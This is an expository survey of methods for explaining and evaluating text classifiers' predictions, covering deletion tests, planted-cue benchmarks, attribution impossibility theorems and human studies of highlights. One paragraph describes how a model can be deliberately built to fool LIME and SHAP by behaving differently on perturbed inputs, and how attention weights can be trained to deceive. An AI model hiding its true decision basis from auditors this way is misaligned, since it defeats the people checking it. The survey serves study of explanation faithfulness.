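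Classifiers often keep the same label when an edit should change it in a person's judgment. The 2019 paper *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* measured this in a different task, deciding how a hypothesis relates to a premise, such as whether it follows from the premise. Some of its pairs have a premise revised so that the same hypothesis gets a different label. A model trained on 500,000 original pairs was correct on 90.4% of original test pairs but only 54.3% of those with revised premises. With 8,300 training pairs, including revisions instead of training only on originals raised accuracy on the revised-premise pairs from 44.6% to 64.6% but lowered it on original pairs from 77.8% to 73.5%.

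An explanation needs edits that change the classifier's label, whereas training data need edits that change the correct label. The best size of edit may also differ. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that minimal edits make the changes too simple. Training on their freer rewrites of reviews improved sentiment classifiers on both familiar and new kinds of text, and in some settings worked better than training on edits written by people. This freedom is a drawback when explaining a prediction. If "Not good, but charming" becomes "A warm film with a wonderful cast", the label will probably change, but a reader can't tell that removing "not" would have been enough.

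## Did the model use the words that were marked?

An explanation can convince people and still be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge trusts the explanation given for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

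They also argue that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Correct labels can't be used either, because an explanation must also account for the model's mistakes, such as labelling "Not good, but charming" as negative. Nor is an explanation necessarily faithful because it helps users make better decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that marks random content words when the prediction is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which predictions to trust, although the marks have nothing to do with how the model works.

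Researchers have no agreed definition of a model's "reasoning process", so they test for properties they expect faithful explanations to have. Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions behind these tests. The first is that models that always make the same predictions reason in the same way and so should get the same explanation. This is doubtful, since two networks can give the same log-odds for every version of a review but compute the interaction between "not" and "good" differently. The second is that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs when it makes similar decisions. This is hard to test on text, where the smallest possible edit is a whole word and may reverse the meaning. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. Deletion tests, the most common kind, depend on this assumption, although "not" and "good" clearly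 violate it.

### Deleting the marked words

The usual argument for deletion tests has two premises. The first is that removing a word the model used changes the model's output, and the second is that the shortened text is a fair test of the model. The conclusion is that the most faithful explanation is the one whose top words cause the largest drop when removed.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of datasets for evaluating explanations, turned this argument into two measures:

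$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Here m(x)ⱼ is the probability that the model gives to its predicted label j for the text x, and r is the set of marked words. Comprehensiveness measures how far the probability falls when the marked words are gone, so higher is better. Sufficiency measures how far it falls when only the marked words remain, so lower is better. For "Not good, but charming", which the classifier labels negative with a probability of 73%, four possible explanations get these values:

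| Marked words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| not | 0.68 | 0 |
| good | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| charming | −0.15 | 0.46 |
| not, good | 0.46 | −0.15 |

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency give different best markings even for three words and a classifier whose behaviour we know completely. Marking only "not" scores best on comprehensiveness. Marking "good" as well lowers that score because the deletion then also removes a word that, without "not", counts as praise. But "not" and "good" together score best on sufficiency, and they are the smallest set that keeps the label negative whatever happens to the rest of the review.

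The first premise fails when words are redundant. In the review where "superb" or "wonderful" alone is enough for log-odds of +3, an explanation that marks only "superb" has a comprehensiveness of zero, as if the classifier had ignored the word, and a sufficiency of zero, which is close to ideal. An explanation that marks both words has a comprehensiveness of 0.45 if the rest of the review is neutral. Deleting several words at once therefore helps only if the explanation marks all the substitutes.

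The second premise fails when the deletion itself confuses the model, as in Kim and colleagues' example of the missing comma. A comparison with randomly chosen words gives some idea of the damage, and DeYoung and colleagues include one. They delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words in turn and average the results, which spares them from choosing one cut-off. On film reviews with an average length of 774 tokens, and a classifier that combines BERT with an LSTM, they obtained:

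| Scores from | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random numbers | 0.058 | 0.330 |

All three methods clearly beat random scores, so they find words that matter to this classifier. Their ranking is less certain. LIME's advantage over attention in sufficiency is only 0.004, and its larger advantage in comprehensiveness may come partly from the test, which deletes words just as LIME does. Attention had the lowest comprehensiveness but agreed best with the words people had marked.

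DeYoung and colleagues do not score the faithfulness of models that select words before predicting, such as Lei and colleagues' model, because they consider such models faithful by construction. Jacovi and Goldberg object to such exemptions and want every claim of built-in interpretability tested. Their caution seems right here, since the choice of words could itself signal the label.

A broader comparison, *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020), came to a different conclusion about which methods to use. It compared explanation methods on three tasks and three types of model. Besides faithfulness, it measured properties such as how well an explanation indicates the model's confidence and how well it agrees with human annotations. According to its author's later summary in *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022),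 gradient-based methods did best across the tasks and models, whereas LIME had beaten the gradient on both measures on the ERASER film reviews. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they define a good explanation differently, but together they give developers little help in choosing a method.

### Cue words with a known effect

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows how much methods can disagree about one word. In explanations of a BERT classifier's prediction for one SST-2 sentence, the size of the gradient ranked "eastwood" at the top, gradient times input and LIME ranked it at the bottom, and Integrated Gradients ranked it in the middle. A developer who suspects that the classifier reacts to people's names could not tell from these rankings whether it does.

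They therefore built classifiers for which they knew the right answer. They copied some reviews from a dataset, inserted made-up tokens that occur nowhere in the original data, and set each copy's label according to the tokens, regardless of what the review said. The copies enlarged the dataset by 20%. They used three rules:

- With a single token, one marker means "negative" and another means "positive".
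- With a token in context, the marker determines the label only if a certain other token is also in the text.
- With an ordered pair, both markers are in the text, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The two-token rules imitate a shortcut that classifiers use in practice. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier findings that BERT classifiers trained on IMDB largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". Those words express a rating only when they appear next to each other. For these rules, the researchers also put one of the tokens into some ordinary reviews without changing the label, so that the classifier would not treat every text with an odd token as a special case.

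The researchers then checked that the classifiers had learned the rules. On test reviews where only the inserted tokens predicted the label, every classifier was correct at least 99.7% of the time, while classifiers trained on the original data were correct 50% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary reviews hardly changed. The researchers got very similar results when they repeated the experiment with tokens that always contradicted the review's original label, which suggests that the first results didn't depend on the classifiers also using the review's sentiment when it agreed with the tokens.

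An explanation should rank the inserted tokens highest. Precision here is the share of the top-ranked words that are inserted tokens, counting the top one word for the single-token rule and the top two for the other rules. The table gives the precision on the two sentiment datasets. "Gradient size" is the length of the gradient vector for a word. Integrated Gradients uses the unknown-word symbol as its baseline in the LSTM and the mask symbol in BERT.

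| Model and method | SST-2: single | SST-2: context | SST-2: order | IMDB: single | IMDB: context | IMDB: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient size | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| LSTM, Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
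| BERT, gradient size | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| BERT, Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The best method depends on the model. Gradient size finds nearly everything in BERT, but in the LSTM it finds only about half the tokens when there are two. A precision of 0.5 can mean that a method always finds one token and ranks the other low. In a third dataset, of toxic comments, a reader would have to go 26 places down the LSTM's list on average to find both tokens of the context rule, compared with two places for BERT. Gradient times input does much better on the LSTM than on BERT. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because of its residual connections, which let information skip layers,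 but they did not test this.

How well a method works also depends on the type of cue. Every method except gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on BERT almost always finds a single-token cue, but this is little evidence that it will find harder ones. In the LSTM, gradient times input has perfect precision on IMDB when the cue is a single token, so researchers who planted only single tokens would have recommended it. Its precision falls to 0.35 when the marker needs a second token to take effect.

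Details that papers often mention only in passing changed the results as much as the choice of method. On BERT and SST-2, averaging the entries of a word's gradient instead of taking their length lowered the precision for the single token from 0.99 to 0.41, because positive and negative entries cancel in an average. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another team, which used averages, found planted tokens in SST-2 only 12% to 13% of the time. For Integrated Gradients on BERT, the all-zero baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for text gave a precision of 0.29, the same as gradient times input, while the mask symbol gave 0.71. With the mask symbol, explaining the probability instead of the logit lowered precision to 0.48. LIME's precision on BERT for ordered pairs in IMDB rose from 0.44 with 100 samples to 0.70 with 1,000, but only to 0.71 with 3,000.

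LIME is rarely the best method in the table, but it is the only one that never scores below 0.66, so it looks like the safest choice for someone who doesn't know how well gradient methods work on their model. For BERT, the evidence favours gradient size. Extending this advice to newer models would be rash, because in Jantsch and colleagues' test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, plain gradients ranked the words of IMDB reviews no better than chance.

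Planted tokens are also easy to find because they predict the label perfectly, whereas a word like "back" in the Amazon reviews shifts the prediction somewhat and appears alongside real opinions that also affect it. The test checks whether a method finds the right words but not whether it gives them the right sign, and gradient size has no sign. Each result comes from a single trained model, so small differences in the table mean little. Still, this is better evidence of faithfulness than a deletion test, because the researchers knew before computing any explanation which words the model had to use.

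### What SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot tell us

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in general, a positive score for a word does not show that more of it would raise the output, and a score of zero does not show that the word makes no difference, though people often read the scores this way. The theorem applies to every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

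A model with one feature shows why. The functions f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = 3x − 2x² both rise from 0 at the baseline x = 0 to 1 at the input x = 1, so completeness forces the score to be +1 for both. But at the input, the slope is +1 for f₁ and −1 for f₂, so a small increase in x raises one model's output and lowers the other's, and nobody can tell from the score which model they have.

The general proof works similarly. It considers models whose output near the input depends on a single feature. Because the method is linear and complete, that feature's score must equal the output at the input minus the average output over the baseline. Changing the function far from the input changes this difference without affecting anything nearby. A model can therefore combine any behaviour near the input with any score.

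Bilodeau and colleagues state the consequence as a limit on tests. Suppose a user has to decide from the scores whether the output follows behaviour A or behaviour B near the input, for example rising or falling. Specificity is the chance of a correct answer in the worst case among models with behaviour A, and sensitivity is the same for behaviour B. The theorem is

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

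A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem has three conditions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around its present value. The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about. The family of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question with simple piecewise linear functions everywhere else. Ordinary neural networks meet the last condition. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes the theorem as being about very complex functions, but the functions in the proof need only a few linear pieces outside the neighbourhood.

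Bilodeau and colleagues also examine how often these methods fail outside the worst case. They prove that for the functions axⁿ − x with a randomly chosen a, under suitable baselines, the sign of the score differs from the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained networks on tabular data and images, and found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at identifying which way to change a feature or whether the model responds to it. Gradients and LIME sometimes did better on the simpler tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. They ran no experiments on text.

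The theorem applies to continuous features, and a word is either present or absent, so the theorem does not strictly cover SHAP scores for deleted words. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to extend to discrete features only if these have more than a few possible values. The same problem still arises in the running example, where deleting "good" raises the log-odds by 1 in the classifier that handles negation and lowers them by 0.5 in the linear classifier with the same Shapley values.

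Despite the theorem, most methods identify a linear model correctly, and the plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. One can also always run the model on the changes one cares about, which Bilodeau and colleagues recommend once the question is clear. For the effect of deleting one word, this takes one extra run and is the same as leave-one-out. The theorem also does not contradict the claim that Shapley values divide up a score as intended.

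Other impossibility results concern features that tend to occur together. *Sum-of-Parts* proves that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, whereas scores for groups of features can succeed on them. This supports scoring "not good" as a unit. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. Its proof assumes only the Rashomon property, roughly that equally good models can rely on different features. The result matters more to a developer who retrains a classifier and finds that "superb" now ranks above "wonderful" than to someone who wants to explain one prediction by one fixed model.

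In all these results, the explanations are misleading by accident, but Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that someone can also build a model to mislead LIME and SHAP on purpose. Both methods are vulnerable because they run the model mostly on altered inputs. For example, a classifier could use the name of the film studio to label intact reviews and ordinary sentiment words to label reviews with words missing. LIME would report the sentiment words, because nearly all of its samples have words missing, even though those words don't affect the label of any real review. A deletion test would have trouble exposing this, since it also runs the model on incomplete texts. DeYoung and colleagues cite work from 2020 showing that attention weights can be deceptive in a similar way, and that it is easy to train a model to produce such weights.

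### Language models as sentiment classifiers

A language model can classify a review by writing "positive" or "negative" as its next word. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, from January 2026, found a flaw in a popular way of testing explanations for such models. The test scales the attribution scores to between 0 and 1, then uses each score as the probability of keeping that word's vector. A word with a score of 0.9 keeps its vector 90% of the time and otherwise has it set to zero. If the explanation is good, the model's output should stay the same when the scores are used as probabilities of keeping words, and change when they are used as probabilities of removing them.

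The flaw is that a method that gives words high scores overall keeps more of them. On IMDB with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average, while most gradient-based methods kept about 20. Because random scores left more of the review in place, they got 0.132 for preserving the output, against 0.089 for the best established method tested.

The proposed correction raises all of a method's scores for a text to the same power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

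$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where m is the number of tokens and sᵢ is the score of token i. If three words have scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, their average is 0.5, and squaring them brings it down to 0.33 without changing the ranking. Every method then keeps the same expected number of words. The evaluation repeats this for nineteen values of π between 0.05 and 0.95 and summarises the results by the area under the curve.

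With this correction, random scores came last at preserving the output on both SST-2 and IMDB for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, as they should in a sound test. The results for removal are more troubling because random scores came second out of nine methods on SST-2 for one model and first for the other. Removing words at random changed the model's output more than removing the words that Integrated Gradients or attention scored as important.

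One possible reason is that the test compares the probabilities of every word in the vocabulary, not just "positive" and "negative". Zeroing words throughout a short sentence might make the model less likely to answer with either label, and this would count as a large effect. The paper leaves open why most methods beat random scores only when π is above about a half. It also describes random scores as performing poorly under the corrected measures, which is true on average but not for removal on SST-2.

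The paper also introduces its own attribution method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention. It has the best average result for removal on both models, but on one of them this lead comes entirely from a question-answering dataset with unusually large values. Without that dataset, Value Zeroing, which measures the effect of setting a token's vector to zero, has the highest average, just ahead of last-layer attention. On the other model, Grad-ELLM leads the next method by 0.520 to 0.517. The correction improves the test, but the results do not yet show which explanation of a language model's sentiment label to believe. The paper also acknowledges that setting vectors to zero is still an unnatural change.

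### Explaining by internal features instead of words

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, October 2026) changes the model's internal state in most of its experiments, rather than deleting words. It does this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Researchers like these features because many of them respond to something recognisable, which individual neurons often don't. The experiments use GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features for its seventh layer.

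To connect the features with sentiment, Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict SST-2 labels from the feature values at the last token. The linear probe reached 76.1% accuracy and the neural network 73.5%. They then used SHAP to score how much each feature contributed to a probe's output. They also increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2, or set it to zero, and measured how this changed how likely GPT-2 was to produce "wonderful" rather than "awful" as the next word. If the SHAP scores are faithful to GPT-2, features with high scores should have large effects, and the signs of the scores and effects should agree.

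SHAP scores agreed only weakly with the effects. Across 116 features, the rank correlation between their sizes was 0.26 for the linear probe and 0.28 for the neural one, where 1 would be perfect agreement. With signs included, it was −0.05 and −0.16, neither clearly different from zero. On the neural probe, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input agreed with each other at 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them describes the model correctly.

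SHAP values are exact for a linear probe, so these results do not show that SHAP described the probes wrongly. The experiment tests whether an explanation of the probe also holds for GPT-2, which may use the features differently. The near-zero result for signs also comes from how the researchers averaged the SHAP values. They averaged each feature's signed values over 2,000 texts, and for a linear probe this average equals the feature's weight times the difference between its mean in those texts and its mean in 100 background texts. Both groups are random samples of the same dataset, so the difference is mostly noise, and another background sample could reverse the sign. The probe's weights themselves do not have this problem, and their signed correlation with the effects was 0.41.

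Xie and Al-Moubayed also compared these averages with SHAP scores for each individual text. Across all features, the individual scores were far better at predicting which features had large effects, with a correlation of 0.41 on the linear probe against −0.27 for the averages. But setting an inactive feature to zero has no effect, and the individual scores reflect which features are active in a text. Among active features only, the advantage disappeared (0.20 against 0.29). The individual scores were still better at predicting the direction of the effects, with a correlation of 0.14 against −0.31. Xie and Al-Moubayed rightly describe this as an advantage of local explanations, but 0.14 is a low correlation, and most of the gap comes from the averages' negative correlation.

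To create cases with a known answer, the researchers either deleted the only sentiment word from a text or added a clause to a neutral text, such as "it was" followed by a sentiment word. GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction 77% of the time after deletions and 70% after insertions. They then checked whether SHAP ranked the features that had changed above randomly chosen ones. It did so 79% of the time for insertions and 52% for deletions, where chance is 50%.

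The study concludes that attribution detects the presence of an influence more reliably than its absence. This may be right, but word position could also explain the difference between insertions and deletions. The study reads the features at the last token, and inserted sentiment words are always right before the end of the text, while deleted words could have been anywhere. Inserting words at the beginning of the text would test this explanation.

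Finally, Xie and Al-Moubayed tested whether SST-2 is too simple to separate explanation methods. If the labels depended only on a few obvious sentiment words, any method that found those words would do well, and a method that handles interactions would show no advantage. They compared the linear probe with a bag-of-words classifier based on a list of sentiment words. The classifier's accuracy was 62.9%, 13.2 points below the probe's, and they had decided beforehand to count a gap of at most three points as a near tie. They also found that the twenty features with the highest SHAP scores were hardly more active when a text contained a word from the list. The average correlation was 0.06, and their threshold for a strong link was 0.25.

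This shows that the probe does more than spot the words on the list. It is weaker evidence that SST-2 requires more than word-spotting, because a short list misses most of the words that carry opinions. The word lists from Pang and colleagues' students also did much worse than bag-of-words classifiers that learned from the reviews. The study's three subsets add up to 67,349 texts, so it used the larger version of SST-2, which includes short phrases. When a phrase contains no listed word, a list-based classifier has to guess. A bag-of-words classifier with the full vocabulary would be a fairer comparison. If it matched the probe's 76.1%, SST-2 could still be too simple to tell the methods apart.

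## What people make of the highlighted words

Plausibility, an explanation's agreement with the reasons a person would give, conflicts with faithfulness when a classifier relies on something that people consider irrelevant. Suppose a linear classifier has learned from its training data that reviewers usually praise films by Clint Eastwood. "Eastwood" has a weight of +3, "warm" +0.5 and "dull" −0.5. The classifier gives "A warm film by Eastwood" log-odds of +3.5 and labels it positive. A faithful explanation ranks the director's name first, which would look like a mistake to most readers. An explanation that marked only "warm" would look right, but readers couldn't tell from it that the classifier also labels "A dull film by Eastwood" positive, with a probability of 92%.

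### Human rationales

In 2007, Omar Zaidan, Jason Eisner and Christine Piatko asked annotators to highlight "rationales", the passages in film reviews that justified the label. They then made copies of each review with a rationale masked, and trained the classifier to be less sure of the label for the copies than for the original. Researchers have since used such annotations to grade explanations, as DeYoung and colleagues did with film reviews in ERASER.

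A rationale depends on the text and its label, so it is the same for every classifier that gives that label. An annotator would mark "warm" in the Eastwood review. An explanation that marks only "warm" gets a perfect 1 on the ROC-AUC measure from the LIME-LLM experiment. The faithful explanation gets 0.75, because "warm" outranks three of the four other words but not the director's name. Retraining the classifier to ignore directors would change the correct explanation but not the rationale.

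Annotators also leave out relevant words. Zaidan and his colleagues asked them to highlight enough to support the label, not every relevant passage. If a review contains "superb" and "wonderful" and the annotator highlights only "superb", an explanation that correctly marks "wonderful" counts as wrong.

Agreement with rationales shows whether an explanation will seem reasonable to readers. We can also use it to judge the classifier, but only if we already know that the explanation is faithful. In that case, low agreement means that the classifier uses evidence people would reject, as it does with "Eastwood". Otherwise, low agreement could be due to the classifier, the explanation or an incomplete rationale.

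### Predicting what the classifier will do

Researchers can also test whether people predict a model's outputs better after seeing explanations, a property called simulatability. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured this with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students worked with film reviews and a neural classifier, or with census records and a model that predicts income.

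In the forward test, students saw 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new ones. They studied the same 16 examples again with explanations, then made a second set of predictions for the new ones. In the counterfactual test, students saw an example, the model's prediction and an edited version of the example. They predicted the model's output for the edited version, first without and then with an explanation of the original prediction. Half of the model's predictions on the original examples were wrong, so students could not succeed by working out the true label.

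On film reviews, students were right 62.7% of the time before they saw explanations. The table shows how much their accuracy changed, with the 95% margin of error, and how they rated each kind of explanation on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Explanation | Change in accuracy (points) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | 4.78 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | 3.86 |
| A similar review (prototype) | +3.7 ± 9.7 | 4.45 |
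| Edits that lead to the opposite label | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 3.85 |
| All four combined | +3.8 ± 11.1 | 4.47 |

None of these changes is distinguishable from zero, but the margins of error are wide, partly because some conditions had only about three complete tests. LIME's true effect on film reviews, for example, could be anywhere from −9 to +11 points. When the results were grouped by dataset, the only clear gain was 11.3 points for LIME on the income data. Even this is less certain than it looks, because with ten combinations of method and dataset, there is a roughly 13% chance that at least one would look this strong if no explanation had any effect.

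Two of the reviews suggest when word weights help. The classifier labelled "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" positive. LIME counted "funny" and "moment" toward that label and "sucks" against it. The edited version kept the first two words and replaced "sucks" with the similarly negative "bothers", so the weights correctly suggested that the label would stay positive. With LIME or the similar review, five of six responses were correct, up from three.

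The model labelled the other review, "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", negative after three of its words were changed. LIME had given each of the five words it highlighted a weight below 0.04, and the constant in its linear model was 0.91, so nothing in its explanation suggested that these edits would matter. Anchors had named "bittersweet" as sufficient for the positive label, but the edits removed that word, and the rule does not cover reviews without it.

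The students' ratings were a poor guide to which explanations helped. LIME had the highest average rating for film reviews but almost no measured benefit. In the counterfactual test on reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer. Hase and Bansal found no evidence of a relationship, though this range doesn't rule out a modest one.

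### Deciding with the classifier's help

Explanations might still help people who make the final decision with a model's advice. Earlier studies reported such a benefit, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the models in these studies were more accurate alone than the people they advised. In one study, people detected deceptive reviews with 51% accuracy alone and 75% with the model's help, while the model alone reached 87%. People would have done better by accepting every recommendation.

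Bansal and colleagues chose 50 beer reviews and 50 Amazon book reviews on which people and a RoBERTa classifier were about equally accurate. The classifier was right on 84% of each set. About 100 crowdworkers in each group judged whether the reviews were positive or negative. They earned a bonus for accuracy above 90%, which they could not reach by always following the classifier. One group worked without the classifier, another saw its label and confidence, and the others also saw highlighted words.

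On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the classifier's label and confidence, they reached 89%, better than either they or the classifier did alone. When they also saw LIME's highlights for the recommended label, they reached 88%. The highlights brought no significant improvement on the book reviews either. Phrases that one of the researchers had chosen by hand did no better than LIME's, although more participants called them useful (53% against 38% on the beer reviews).

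The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews, highlights for the recommended label made people more accurate when the classifier was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For example, in "Not good, but charming", highlights that support the label "negative" mark "not good" and leave "charming" plain. About three in ten of the participants who mentioned using the highlights said that the highlights helped them read faster, and a fast reader might not consider "charming". In a pilot study, highlighting the evidence for both labels reduced both the harm when the classifier was wrong and the benefit when it was right.

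The book reviews were an exception, because highlights for the recommended label improved participants' accuracy by 5% when the classifier was wrong. Most people could spot the classifier's mistakes on these reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely less on the classifier.

The classifier's confidence scores were also hard to improve on. In each set, the 25 reviews with the lowest confidence contained seven of the classifier's eight mistakes, so participants who saw the scores already knew where to be careful. The researchers had adjusted the scores to match the classifier's real error rates, so the experiment does not show whether highlights would add more when confidence is misleading.

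### How readers see the shading

Highlights can also fail because readers misjudge how much importance the shading indicates. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 review sentences each, shading each word at a random intensity. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. Because the shading was random, any link between the ratings and a property such as word length had to come from the readers.

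Participants rated short words as less important than long words with the same shading. This may be because long words have a larger coloured area, and the effect disappeared with bar charts. Participants also gave higher ratings to words in short sentences and to words with strong sentiment. The effect of sentiment suggests that people partly report what they themselves would find important, so a reader may underrate a comma or a director's name even when an explanation marks it strongly.

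Schuff and colleagues also list a word's position in the sentence among the factors that can matter, but this result is less secure than the one for length. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) again used random shading, this time with 64 people, Wikipedia sentences and a supposed fact-checking model. They reproduced the effect of word length but found no significant effect of position.

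The main question was whether shading one word affects how people see the next. When two words formed a phrase, such as "New York", strong shading on the first tended to raise the rating of the second, while strong shading on an unrelated neighbour tended to lower it. This could matter for "not good", where the two words often have very different scores. But two of the three significant effects only just passed the usual threshold (p = 0.038 and 0.049), and the pattern differed in a second experiment, in which 36 people saw real SHAP values. A word's own shading was by far the best predictor of its rating, so readers mostly see what the colours are meant to show. The distortions are likely to matter most when two words have similar scores.

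Some displays are unreadable. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (Zia and Malik, 2026) examined SHAP and LIME plots for Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew, which are written from right to left. Both tools pass their labels to Matplotlib, a plotting library that until recently drew the letters in the wrong order and did not join the letters of Arabic script. The attribution scores were correct, but readers could not tell which words they belonged to.

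Zia and Malik drew 200 words per language as plot labels and had text-recognition software read them back. The table gives the character error rate, which is the number of corrections needed divided by the length of the word. The "workaround" is a common fix that joins and reorders the letters before plotting.

| Language | Version 3.10.8, default | Version 3.10.8, workaround | Version 3.11.0, default | Version 3.11.0, workaround |
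|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.839 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.815 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.838 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.344 | 0.981 |

Matplotlib 3.11.0, released in June 2026, largely solves the original problem. The remaining errors in Hebrew and Urdu come mostly from the recognition software, which also misreads some correctly drawn words in these languages. But the new version reorders text that the workaround has already reordered, which makes previously readable plots unreadable without showing an error message. Zia and Malik offer a package that works with both versions, although the plots still run from left to right.

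The data contained hate speech and offensive language, but this should not affect how a word is drawn. The greater limitation is that no human readers took part. In Hebrew, the old default reversed the order of the letters but left each letter intact, so a patient reader could probably decipher a label that the software scored as almost entirely wrong.

### Words whose role is not obvious

A reader can see which word is highlighted and still not know why it matters. *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024) studied Amazon reviews in which "problems" counts toward "positive" because satisfied customers write "no more problems". "Fit" counts toward "negative" for car products because customers tend to mention the fit only when it is bad. The researchers used logistic regression on single words and removed very common words, which normally include "no"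 and "not", so "problems" probably had to stand in for "no problems".

These explanations are global, since a word has the same weight in every review. The same puzzle arises in local explanations, because such a classifier would also count "problems" toward "positive" in a review that complains of "problems with" a product.

Qu and colleagues recruited 300 people and showed each of them four such words. Removing these words significantly reduced the classifier's accuracy. Without help, participants correctly guessed whether a word pointed to a positive or negative review half the time, no better than chance. In only a quarter of cases, they guessed correctly and also accepted that the system should treat the word as strong evidence. Other groups saw example reviews, common phrases containing the word, a pie chart of how often the word occurred in positive and negative reviews, or the pie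 chart with either the examples or the phrases.

The pie chart alone made participants more likely to judge the direction correctly and to accept the word as evidence. But they were not significantly better at describing when a reviewer would use the word that way, and they did not find the system more understandable or trustworthy. Example reviews alone improved the descriptions but did not significantly improve judgments of direction. Phrases together with the pie chart improved judgments of direction, acceptance of the word as evidence, and descriptions.

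Like a highlight, the pie chart shows a word's direction and strength but doesn't explain them. If people respond to highlights in the same way, they may accept that a word matters without learning whether the classifier should rely on it. That does little harm for "problems", but for "Eastwood" it would mean trusting a bad cue.

### Putting the scores into words

Because single words leave out so much, one could instead write the explanation out or let the model explain itself. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared these two approaches on question answering rather than sentiment. For each of 1,204 pairs of questions about the same passage, they explained a language model's answer to the first question. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, rather than a person, then read the explanation and predicted the first model's answer to the second question.

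Some explanations inserted the highest-scoring word or sentence of the passage into a fixed template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The scores came from MExGen, a removal method for generated text. Other explanations were the model's own rationales, either a justification written after the answer or the reasoning written before it (a chain of thought). The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

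| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top word, in a template | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Top sentence, in a template | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Top-scoring evidence, reworded by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Justification written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Chain of thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Whether attributions are more useful than the model's own rationales depends on the form of each. An attribution shown as a quoted sentence was much more useful than a justification the model wrote afterwards, but less useful than its chain of thought. Attributions shown as single words were useless, and more fluent wording did not help.

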